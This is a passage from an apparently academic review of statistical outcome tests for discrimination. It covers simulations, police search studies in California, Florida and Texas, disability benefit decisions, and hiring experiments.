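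The standard outcome test did much worse. It indicated discrimination when the thresholds were equal, and often indicated it against the group that the simulated decision maker favoured. In the police data, for example, stopped white pedestrians have the higher base rate, so searches of them tend to succeed more often under equal thresholds. The test then indicates that officers search Black pedestrians on weaker evidence. The real officers may well do so, but the test would give this result even if they didn't.

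The second step treats the estimated risks as the true risks. The simulated decision maker has no information that the model lacks, and no one's outcome is missing. The sweep therefore shows what happens when the likelihood ratio has the bumps seen in these four datasets, but not when it has larger bumps that the estimates miss.

### Decision makers who are not fully consistent

Gaebler and Goel repeated the sweep with decision makers who sometimes accept people below the threshold and reject people above it. A person with risk r in a group with threshold t is selected with probability

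Φ((logit(r) − logit(t)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Someone exactly at the threshold has an even chance, and a larger σ means less consistent decisions. They set σ to half the standard deviation of the log-odds of risk in each dataset, which is 0.62 for loans, 0.36 for bail, 0.45 for police searches and 0.51 for law school. With the loan setting and a threshold of 0.8, the bank accepts 19 percent of applicants whose risk is 0.7 and 90 percent of those whose risk is 0.9.

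The results were similar, but the tests differed even more. The robust outcome test rarely indicated discrimination when the decision maker treated both groups the same, and it usually detected a double standard. Where base rates differed substantially and decisions depended only weakly on risk, the standard outcome test essentially always indicated a lower standard for the group with the lower base rate, whatever the real standards were. This happened because a decision maker who pays little attention to risk selects something close to a random sample of each group, so each group's success rate is close to its base rate.

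In these simulations σ is the same for both groups, so the general theorem's condition on decision makers always holds and only the condition on risks can fail.

Unequal consistency can make the test give the wrong answer even if the two groups are identical, as in the earlier example with two copies of group D. The direction of the mistake depends on the share of people the decision maker selects. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) studies an evaluator who sees each candidate's true value plus an error and selects everyone for whom the sum exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. If the evaluator would select fewer than half of the candidates without any error, adding error raises the selection rate and lowers the average value of those selected. If the evaluator would select more than about 80 percent,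 a little error lowers the selection rate and raises the average value. Between those rates, error lowers both.

The robust outcome test gives a false finding in the first two cases. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the evaluator judges one group perfectly and the other with errors whose standard deviation is 0.5.

| Common threshold | Selection rates (perfect, noisy) | Average value of those selected (perfect, noisy) | Robust outcome test |
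|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16%, 19% | 1.53, 1.29 | Discrimination against the group judged perfectly |
| −1.28 | 90%, 87% | 0.195, 0.212 | Discrimination against the group judged noisily |

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds a related reversal when an evaluator fills a fixed number of places. The group with less variable estimates is underrepresented when there are places for fewer than half of the candidates, and the other group is underrepresented when there are places for more than half. The paper calls the first case the most common, and the table's error is also larger in that case.

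### Different base rates

The robust outcome test was inconclusive over a larger area of the map when base rates were further apart, and the area was especially large for law school. To see whether this holds more generally, Gaebler and Goel replaced the estimated risks with beta distributions that had the same total count in both groups. They varied one base rate from 10 to 90 percent in steps of ten points and the other from 1 to 99 percent, and they doubled the total count repeatedly from 1 to 64. For each combination, they tried all pairs of thresholds from 1 to 99 percent and recorded how often the test was conclusive. It was conclusive less often when the gap in base rates was larger.

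Two groups with the same total count and base rate are identical, so any difference in thresholds gives one of them a lower decision rate and a higher success rate. As the base rates move apart, the test can detect a double standard only if the gap in thresholds is large enough to outweigh the difference between the groups. The next table shows how large the gap must be when the total count is 10 and group 0 has a base rate of 0.5.

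| Base rate of group 1 | Group 1's threshold must exceed this for the test to detect discrimination against group 1, if group 0's is 0.5 | Group 0's threshold must exceed this for the test to detect discrimination against group 0, if group 1's is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.8, a bank could require a 75 percent chance of repayment from one group and 50 percent from the other, and the test would not detect it, whichever group faced the higher requirement.

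The beta sweep gives every pair of thresholds equal weight, including pairs such as 1 and 99 percent that no bank would use. Extreme pairs are the easiest to detect, so the sweep's percentages are not the chances of catching a real offender.

Equal total counts guarantee the MLRP, so the test could not have produced a false finding anywhere in this sweep. The sweep measures how much discrimination the test misses, but not how the test behaves when the MLRP fails.

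### A pair of groups that defeats the test

In Gaebler and Goel's published counterexample, a single 50 percent threshold leads to lending rates of 50 and 38 percent and repayment rates of 62 and 67 percent, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group. Beta distributions with base rates of 0.50 and 0.43, and total counts of 10 and about 4, reproduce all four rates. With these distributions, the bank's information would explain 9 percent of the variance in outcomes in the first group and 20 percent in the second. About 500 borrowers from each group would be enough to make the five-point gap in repayment statistically significant.

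A twofold difference is much larger than the one Blattner and Nelson measured for US credit scores in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). The scores' fit was 16 to 18 percent lower for minority and low-income consumers by the share of variance explained, and 7 to 9 percent lower by AUC. The simulations leave a wide gap between the bumps in Gaebler and Goel's four datasets, which did little harm, and their counterexample, which did a lot. The credit data may fall inside that gap.

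### How unequal the information can be

Calculation can fill part of the gap. Suppose the evidence about borrowers is normally distributed, with the same spread for repayers and defaulters, as in the section on mathematical conditions. Group 0 has a base rate of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.760. Group 1 has a lower base rate, but its repayers and defaulters are easier to tell apart. The table shows how high group 1's AUC must be before a common threshold produces a false finding of discrimination against that group.

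| Base rate of group 1 | AUC that produces a false finding at a threshold of 0.5 | AUC that produces a false finding at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.779 | 0.773 |
| 0.40 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
| 0.30 | 0.823 | 0.806 |
| 0.20 | 0.851 | 0.828 |

If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, an AUC that is 8 percent lower in group 0 is enough to make the test give a false finding at either threshold. The AUC gap in the credit data is the same size, but there the group with the lower AUC also has the lower repayment rate, which makes a false finding less likely. For example, if group 1 had a base rate of 0.6 and an AUC of 0.80, the test would give a false finding only if the common threshold were below about 0.11, and a bank with such a threshold would lend to 97 percent of both groups.

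False findings near these limits are also small. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.80 in group 1, the repayment rates differ by less than a percentage point, and an auditor would need about 27,000 borrowers from each group to detect the difference.

The index in *Bias at the Borderline* is meant to answer the same question for peer review. It equals 1 + |outcome gap| / (0.5 × (|acceptance gap| + 0.001)), so for given gaps it takes the same value whatever the distributions of quality look like. In the table's second row, the variance of the log strength of the evidence is only 1.35 times as large in group 1 as in group 0, and the test already fails at a threshold of 0.5. The similar variances of reviewers' scores give some reassurance about peer review, but comparing them with the index adds nothing.

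A fuller simulation would keep Gaebler and Goel's sweep of thresholds but degrade the information about one group at a time. A simple way to do this is to pull each person's risk r towards the group's base rate μ:

r′ = μ + k(r − μ), with k between 0 and 1.

The base rate stays the same, and a decision maker with poorer information could hold the new risks and still be calibrated. The share of variance explained falls to k² times its old value, so a k of about 0.91 reproduces the credit gap and a k of 0.7 cuts the share to about half. The simulation starts from the real distributions, so it keeps their bumps and long tails, unlike a sweep over smooth curves.

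The researcher would lower k gradually, first for the group with the lower base rate and then for the other, since the property fails at different thresholds in the two cases. A second sweep would let σ differ between the groups, which Gaebler and Goel's noisy version does not. For each setting, the researcher would record how often the test indicates discrimination when the thresholds are equal and how often it identifies the wrong group when the thresholds differ. The simulations should include only thresholds that real decision makers might use, because a police force that searches one driver in fifty and a lender that accepts nine applicants in ten depend on opposite ends of the distributions.

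The simulation should also draw samples of realistic size. With unlimited data, a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point counts as a finding, which exaggerates both the test's errors and its power. An auditor with 2,000 loans per group needs to know how large a difference in information would produce a false finding in, say, more than 5 percent of samples.

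## Studies of real decisions: searches, benefits and hiring

Researchers who study real decisions don't know the thresholds, and usually don't know the risks either. Studies of police searches, disability benefits and hiring differ mainly in what they use to make up for this missing information.

### Police searches in California

California's Racial Identity and Profiling Act requires officers to record whom they stop, why, and what they find. The state passed the law in 2015 and extended it to every police agency in 2022. Gaebler and Goel began with more than 4.5 million records of stops by 536 agencies in 2022. They removed stops in which the officer already knew of an arrest warrant or a probation or parole order. They also removed consensual encounters, which agencies record inconsistently, and stops in schools, where officers may need less justification. They then kept only agencies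 with at least 1,000 stops each of Black, Hispanic and white people, which left about 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies.

The search studies tested the decision to search someone, not the decision to stop them. A search succeeds if it turns up contraband, and the people officers could search are those they stopped. A test of stops would first have to settle who could have been stopped. It might use an area's residents or its daytime population, either of which could be weighted by time spent outdoors.

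The robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group only if its members are searched more often and those searches succeed less often. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 of the 56 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The standard outcome test, which uses success rates alone, suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research on policing, and see it as a reason to doubt the standard test even where its findings are plausible.

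The test uses no information about individuals or places, so it can count differences in treatment between neighbourhoods as discrimination. If officers search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike, agency-wide rates can reveal the difference, while a comparison within neighbourhoods would miss it.

### Why the California result depends on evidence from New York

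Gaebler and Goel could not check whether the drivers and pedestrians in these data satisfy the MLRP. Officers record many details only when they search someone, so nobody can estimate the risk of the people they did not search. Gaebler and Goel rely instead on their checks in other datasets, especially the one on police stops in New York. They also argue that the test is most useful when data are this limited, because a researcher with good risk estimates could use other methods.

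In the New York data, stopped white pedestrians had the higher base rate, probably because of discrimination in the stops. The California records are mostly of vehicle stops, which may be less prone to such discrimination, and Gaebler and Goel think stopped white people in California probably have the lower base rate.

This reversal matters because a search threshold is high compared with most people's risk. The robust outcome test is most likely to give a false finding at high thresholds when the group that is easier to judge has the lower base rate (see the section on mathematical conditions). In California, that group would be white drivers if officers judge their risk more accurately.

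Suppose that 4 percent of stopped white drivers and 8 percent of stopped Black drivers carry contraband, and that officers search anyone with a risk of at least 20 percent. The evidence is normally distributed, as in earlier examples, with an AUC of 0.86 for white drivers and 0.80 for Black drivers. Officers search 3.8 percent of white drivers and 9.5 percent of Black drivers, and find contraband in 35 and 33 percent of these searches, respectively. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black drivers. If the AUC were 0.80 for both groups, officers would find contraband in 30 percent of searches of white drivers, and the test would be inconclusive. A difference in accuracy of this size produces a two-point gap in search success rates, so it could not explain a ten-point gap.

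Gaebler and Goel explain how to calculate a standard error for each gap and how to combine the two gaps into an elliptical confidence region, but the counts of 33 and 32 depend only on the signs of the gaps, so they could be partly due to chance. If an agency made 100 searches in each group and about 25 percent succeeded, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the MLRP held and no agency discriminated, each agency would still have up to about an even chance of meeting both conditions by luck. In that worst case we would expect 28 such agencies, and 33 or more would occur about one time in nine. The counts are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and the case for widespread discrimination depends partly on the size of the gaps.

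Gaebler and Goel write that results like theirs can strengthen legal claims of disparate treatment, such as decisions driven by hostility, and of disparate impact, meaning unjustified and avoidable disparities, even unintentional ones. An April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, has since directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability.

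### Comparing officers of different races in Florida

In *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Anwar and Fang (2005) compare officers rather than assume that the risks of two racial groups satisfy the MLRP.

In Anwar and Fang's model, a trooper who stops a car combines everything suspicious about the driver into one index between 0 and 1. Within each race, the MLRP requires that the index's density among drivers who carry contraband, divided by its density among those who do not, rises strictly with the index. This is the outcome version of the property, and Anwar and Fang point out that assuming it loses no generality, because one can always relabel the values of the index in order of their likelihood ratios. They do not restrict how Black drivers' distributions differ from white drivers', so innocent minority drivers may, for instance, be more nervous than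 innocent white drivers.

The property makes a cutoff the best rule, as in Coate and Loury's model of hiring. It also means that a trooper who raises the cutoff will search fewer drivers and find contraband in a larger share of searches.

Each trooper searches a driver if the risk is at least as large as the cost of searching, with the benefit of a successful search set to 1. This cost may depend on the races of the trooper and the driver, and troopers are prejudiced if their cost depends on the driver's race. If no troopers are prejudiced and white troopers have a lower cost than Black troopers, white troopers must search a larger share of both white and Black drivers than Black troopers do. If the ranking of trooper groups by search rate changes with the driver's race, at least one group of troopers is prejudiced.

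The Florida Highway Patrol's records covered 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches by 1,469 troopers from January 2000 to November 2001. Troopers of different races worked in different places. Hispanic troopers, for example, made up 35 percent of the troop that covers Miami but under 2 percent of one in the north-west. Anwar and Fang therefore resampled the troopers so that each race was spread across the stations in the same proportions.

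| Drivers | White troopers: search rate, success rate | Hispanic troopers: search rate, success rate | Black troopers: search rate, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96%, 24.3% | 0.76%, 26.0% | 0.27%, 39.4% |
| Black | 1.74%, 19.9% | 1.21%, 20.8% | 0.35%, 26.0% |
| Hispanic | 1.61%, 8.5% | 0.99%, 14.3% | 0.28%, 21.0% |

White troopers searched the most and Black troopers the least, and the success rates of their searches ranked in the reverse order. Troopers of different races behaved differently, but both rankings were the same whatever the driver's race, so the test found no evidence of relative prejudice.

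This is weak evidence that the troopers were fair. Suppose Black troopers require a 30 percent risk from everyone, while white troopers require 20 percent from white drivers and 10 percent from Black drivers. White troopers are prejudiced, but they search more drivers of both races than Black troopers do, so the order of search rates is the same for both races of driver. Anwar and Fang show that no amount of data would help in such a case. In Boston data from another study, Black officers searched white drivers more often than white officers did, and white officers searched Black drivers more often than Black officers did. That reversal implies prejudice by at least one of the two groups of officers, but does not identify which.

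### What other tests find in the Florida data

The robust outcome test supports a firmer conclusion from the same table. White troopers searched Black drivers more often than white drivers and succeeded less often, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The pattern is the same for Hispanic drivers. Black troopers also searched Black drivers more often and succeeded less often, but they made only about 400 searches, and chance could explain those gaps.

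The robust outcome test gives the firmer conclusion but needs a stronger assumption, the group version of the MLRP. Anwar and Fang's model instead allows troopers to judge white drivers more accurately than Black drivers. We cannot tell from their data which is right.

The table also allows a rough calculation like the one Arnold and colleagues made for strict and lenient bail judges. White troopers searched 0.96 percent of the white drivers they stopped and found contraband on 0.233 percent of those stopped. Black troopers searched 0.27 percent and found contraband on 0.106 percent. So the additional searches by white troopers, 0.69 percent of stops, found contraband about 18 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 18 percent for Black drivers and 6 percent for Hispanic drivers. By this measure, white troopers applied similar standards to white and Black drivers but searched Hispanic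 drivers on much weaker evidence.

The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that white troopers would search everyone whom Black troopers search, and others as well. Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, reports that in 2021 Gelbach tested three implications of the marginal approach on police data from Florida and Texas, and that the data did not satisfy them. Officers may stop different kinds of drivers or differ in how well they judge risk.

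### Troopers who search more in Texas

If officers can rank drivers by risk, those who search more drivers must include lower-risk ones, so their success rate should be lower. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, looked for this pattern in Texas Highway Patrol records and did not find it.

Feigenberg and Miller started with 16 million stops from 2009 to 2015. Troopers may stop one kind of driver more than another, so they kept only stops for speeding, where the offence itself is usually the reason for the stop. They limited the data to state and interstate highways and to Black, Hispanic and white drivers with Texas addresses. This left 5,011,549 stops and 52,932 searches. Troopers had wrongly recorded many Hispanic drivers as white, so the researchers reclassified drivers as Hispanic if their surnames are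 at least 75 percent Hispanic in the census.

Troopers searched 2.2 percent of Black drivers, 1.2 percent of Hispanic drivers and 0.8 percent of white drivers. They found contraband in 33 percent of the searches of Black drivers, 25 percent of those of Hispanic drivers and 37 percent of those of white drivers. The robust outcome test would therefore indicate discrimination against both Black and Hispanic drivers.

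Feigenberg and Miller then compared troopers who worked in the same area at similar times. Some searched almost nobody, while a tenth searched at least 3 percent of drivers. Each additional 100 searches found contraband about 33 times, whether the trooper searched rarely or often. The figure was about 38 for white drivers, 35 to 38 for Black drivers and 30 for Hispanic drivers, and the difference between Black and white drivers was not statistically significant.

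The main threat to this comparison is that troopers who search often may also stop more suspicious drivers. Drivers with two or more previous drug arrests were 5.6 percentage points more likely to be searched, but the troopers who stopped them had search rates only 0.03 points higher than average. The pattern also held among drivers whom several troopers had stopped, and at the borders between patrol areas.

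To fit this result, Feigenberg and Miller modify the MLRP in Anwar and Fang's model so that the ratio of guilty to innocent drivers' densities rises with suspicion up to a point and is constant after that. Troopers can then pick out a suspicious group, but the drivers in it all appear equally likely to carry contraband. The average searched driver is therefore as risky as the marginal one, and the problem of inframarginality disappears.

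The change also affects the group version of the property. If suspicious white drivers all have a risk of 0.38 and suspicious Hispanic drivers all have a risk of 0.30, the ratio of Hispanic to white drivers must rise sharply at 0.30 and fall to zero at 0.38. The two groups' risks therefore do not satisfy the MLRP, and the robust outcome test is no longer guaranteed to be right. For example, if 1 percent of white drivers and 2 percent of Hispanic drivers are suspicious, and troopers search everyone with a risk of at least 0.2, they will search Hispanic drivers twice as often as white drivers and succeed less often, although the threshold is the same for both groups.

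But if troopers had already searched all the suspicious drivers, troopers who searched more would have lower success rates, and in Texas they did not. This suggests that troopers did not search some white drivers with a risk of 0.38 while searching Hispanic drivers with a risk of 0.30, which is a double standard. Feigenberg and Miller say their results would imply bias against Hispanic but not Black drivers if all troopers ranked drivers in the same way. They do not think this condition holds in Texas, because troopers differ in skill.

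The finding for Black drivers is harder to interpret, because two very different situations would look the same in the data:

| | Suspicious drivers, white and Black | Share of them that troopers search, white and Black | Search rate, white and Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troopers treat suspicious drivers differently | 4%, 4% | 20%, 50% | 0.8%, 2.0% |
| Troopers treat suspicious drivers alike | 2%, 5% | 40%, 40% | 0.8%, 2.0% |

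If 36 percent of suspicious drivers in both groups carry contraband, the success rates are also identical. Feigenberg and Miller acknowledge that they can't test for this kind of bias, because they can't count the suspicious drivers whom troopers didn't search. They can still conclude that troopers could search all groups at the same rate, make as many searches as before, and find more contraband, because additional searches of white drivers succeed at least as often as searches of Black and Hispanic drivers.

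### Disability benefits and independent evidence about applicants

In studies of searches and loans, researchers see outcomes only for the people selected. *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors* (Low and Pistaferri, 2025) uses data on both successful and rejected applicants for US disability benefits, which the Social Security Administration pays to people whose health prevents them from working. The study links the agency's records of 1,605 applications to the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. It counts applicants as truly disabled if they reported in the survey that a lasting health problem kept them from working altogether.

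Examiners denied 65 percent of women's applications and 54 percent of men's. But by the survey measure, 51 percent of the women were disabled, compared with 44 percent of the men. If the risks of women and men satisfy the MLRP, the women's lower award rate, despite their higher base rate, is enough to show a double standard.

Low and Pistaferri do not assume the property. First-stage examiners decide from paperwork and never meet the applicant, so the researchers could approximate the examiners' information and use it to estimate each applicant's risk of being disabled, separately for women and men. If examiners deny everyone below a threshold and deny 65 percent of women, the threshold for women must be the risk that 65 percent of women fall below. The estimated threshold was 0.12 higher for women than for men, with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04.

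Similarly, in a regression, women were about 13 percentage points more likely to be denied than men with the same estimated risk, and about 8 points more likely after adjusting for expected benefits, race, marital status and welfare claims. When applicants asked for a second examiner to reconsider, the gap in thresholds fell to 0.05 and was not statistically significant.

The regression is more convincing than the estimated thresholds. A 10-percentage-point increase in estimated risk lowered the chance of denial by only about 2 points, whereas a strict threshold would produce a sharp drop. Either examiners are inconsistent or the estimates miss much of what they saw. The results also depend on women and men describing their health to the survey in the same way. If women were more likely than equally healthy men to say that they could not work, examiners would look stricter towards women than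 they are. In related work, Low and Pistaferri used people's ratings of fictional patients to adjust for such differences and got similar results.

### An example in which the standard outcome test misses discrimination

Low and Pistaferri also argue that the standard outcome test can miss discrimination even when the two groups are identical. For disability benefits, the test would compare the shares of rejected women and men who go on to work. In their example, half of each group is disabled, and examiners require a rating of 0.50 from women and 0.41 from men. The examiners deny 67 percent of women and 53 percent of men, but 57 percent of the rejected applicants in each group are able to work, so the test detects no discrimination.

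The example works only because the ratings are not true risks. Under the distributions Low and Pistaferri chose, 58 percent of applicants with a rating of 0.10 are disabled, compared with 39 percent of those with a rating of 0.41. This violates the outcome version of the MLRP, which always holds for a calibrated probability. If the ratings were true risks, a higher threshold for women would add only riskier women to the rejected pool, and a smaller share of the rejected women would be able to work. The example therefore describes examiners who misjudge applicants, although the paper's model assumes that their estimates are accurate.

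Even with these ratings, the robust outcome test would detect the discrimination if a researcher knew which accepted applicants were disabled. In the example, examiners accept 33 percent of women and 47 percent of men, and 65 percent of the accepted women are disabled, compared with 58 percent of the accepted men.

Employment after rejection is also a poor measure of disability. If employers discriminate against women, fewer rejected women will find jobs, and the test will make the examiners look biased. The survey measure avoids this problem.

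### Hiring experiments and unequal variance

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equivalent except for a detail such as a name that signals the applicant's race, and compare callback rates. Because the researchers write the applications, no unrecorded difference between them can explain a gap in callbacks. But James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that the comparison can mislead if traits not shown on the application vary more in one group than in the other.

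In a simple version of their argument, an employer applies the same standard to everyone and calls back applicants whose résumé quality plus unseen traits exceeds it. Suppose the unseen traits average 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 1.25 for Black applicants.

| Quality of the résumés | Callbacks, white applicants | Callbacks, Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
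| 1.5 below the standard | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 above the standard | 69% | 66% |

The study would find discrimination against white applicants if it used weak résumés and against Black applicants if it used strong ones, even though neither exists. It could also miss real discrimination. If employers required 0.375 more from Black applicants, the weak résumés would get callbacks 6.7 percent of the time in both groups.

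Matching the résumés makes the two groups equal on average, so they satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property only if their distributions are identical.

David Neumark proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). The researcher sends résumés of varying quality and assumes that a better résumé raises an applicant's expected productivity by the same amount in both groups. In the case of hidden discrimination, improving the résumés by 0.5 raises the callback rate from 6.7 percent to 15.9 percent for white applicants and 13.6 percent for Black applicants. These are increases of 0.5 and 0.4 on the scale of a standard normal distribution, so the standard deviation for Black applicants is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times that for white applicants. A callback rate of 6.7 percent puts the average applicant 1.5 standard deviations below the employer's standard.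 On the scale used for résumé quality, that is 1.5 for white applicants and 1.875 for Black applicants, so the researcher recovers the difference of 0.375.

Neumark applied this correction to an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in Boston and Chicago, in which résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.7 percent of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.5 percent. The correction made the estimated discrimination against Black applicants larger. In a 2019 review, Neumark and Judith Rich applied it to earlier experiments. The findings for housing held up, but about half of those for jobs shrank to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Also in 2019, Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button used it in a study of more than 40,000 job applications and found strong evidence of age discrimination against older women but much less against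 older men.

The correction can fail if employers discount a Black applicant's qualifications out of prejudice. A better résumé will then help that applicant less, and the method will overestimate the variance among Black applicants. Researchers who vary several qualifications can check whether the ratio is the same for each qualification.

### What each design can show

| Design | What the researcher needs | Main assumption | What a positive result shows |
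|---|---|---|---|
| Robust outcome test | Decision and success rates for each group | The two groups' risks satisfy the MLRP | Which group faces the stricter threshold |
| Ranking of officers by race | The race of officers and drivers | Officers of each race face similar drivers | At least one group of officers is prejudiced |
| Comparing officers who search more and less | Many searches by officers in the same places | Officers stop similar drivers | Whether additional searches of each group succeed equally often |
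| Independent data on true status | A survey or later diagnosis for everyone | The data are accurate and cover what the decision maker saw | Which group faces the stricter threshold, and by how much |
| Hiring experiment with Neumark's correction | Applications of varying quality | Quality matters equally for both groups | Employers treat equivalent applicants differently |

Only the experiment controls what employers see, but it measures callbacks and can't show how well the workers would have performed. The other designs use data on real decisions with real consequences, but they depend on assumptions about what the decision maker knew.

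The California study attributes bias to agencies, while Shea's method tests each officer separately. The method allows an officer's threshold to vary from stop to stop. It compares settings, such as different hours of the day, in which the officer has the same preferences but meets drivers with different risks. Among the 50 Nashville officers who made the most searches, Shea found six to be biased at the 5 percent significance level. Chance alone would produce two or three such findings among 50 unbiased officers.

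None of these studies measured the likelihood ratio between the groups it compared. The disability data would allow it, since Low and Pistaferri have an estimated risk for every applicant, including those whom examiners rejected. If the 1,605 applications were split into five equal-sized bands of estimated risk, women's share of each band would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so comparing the shares could reveal only a large departure from the MLRP.
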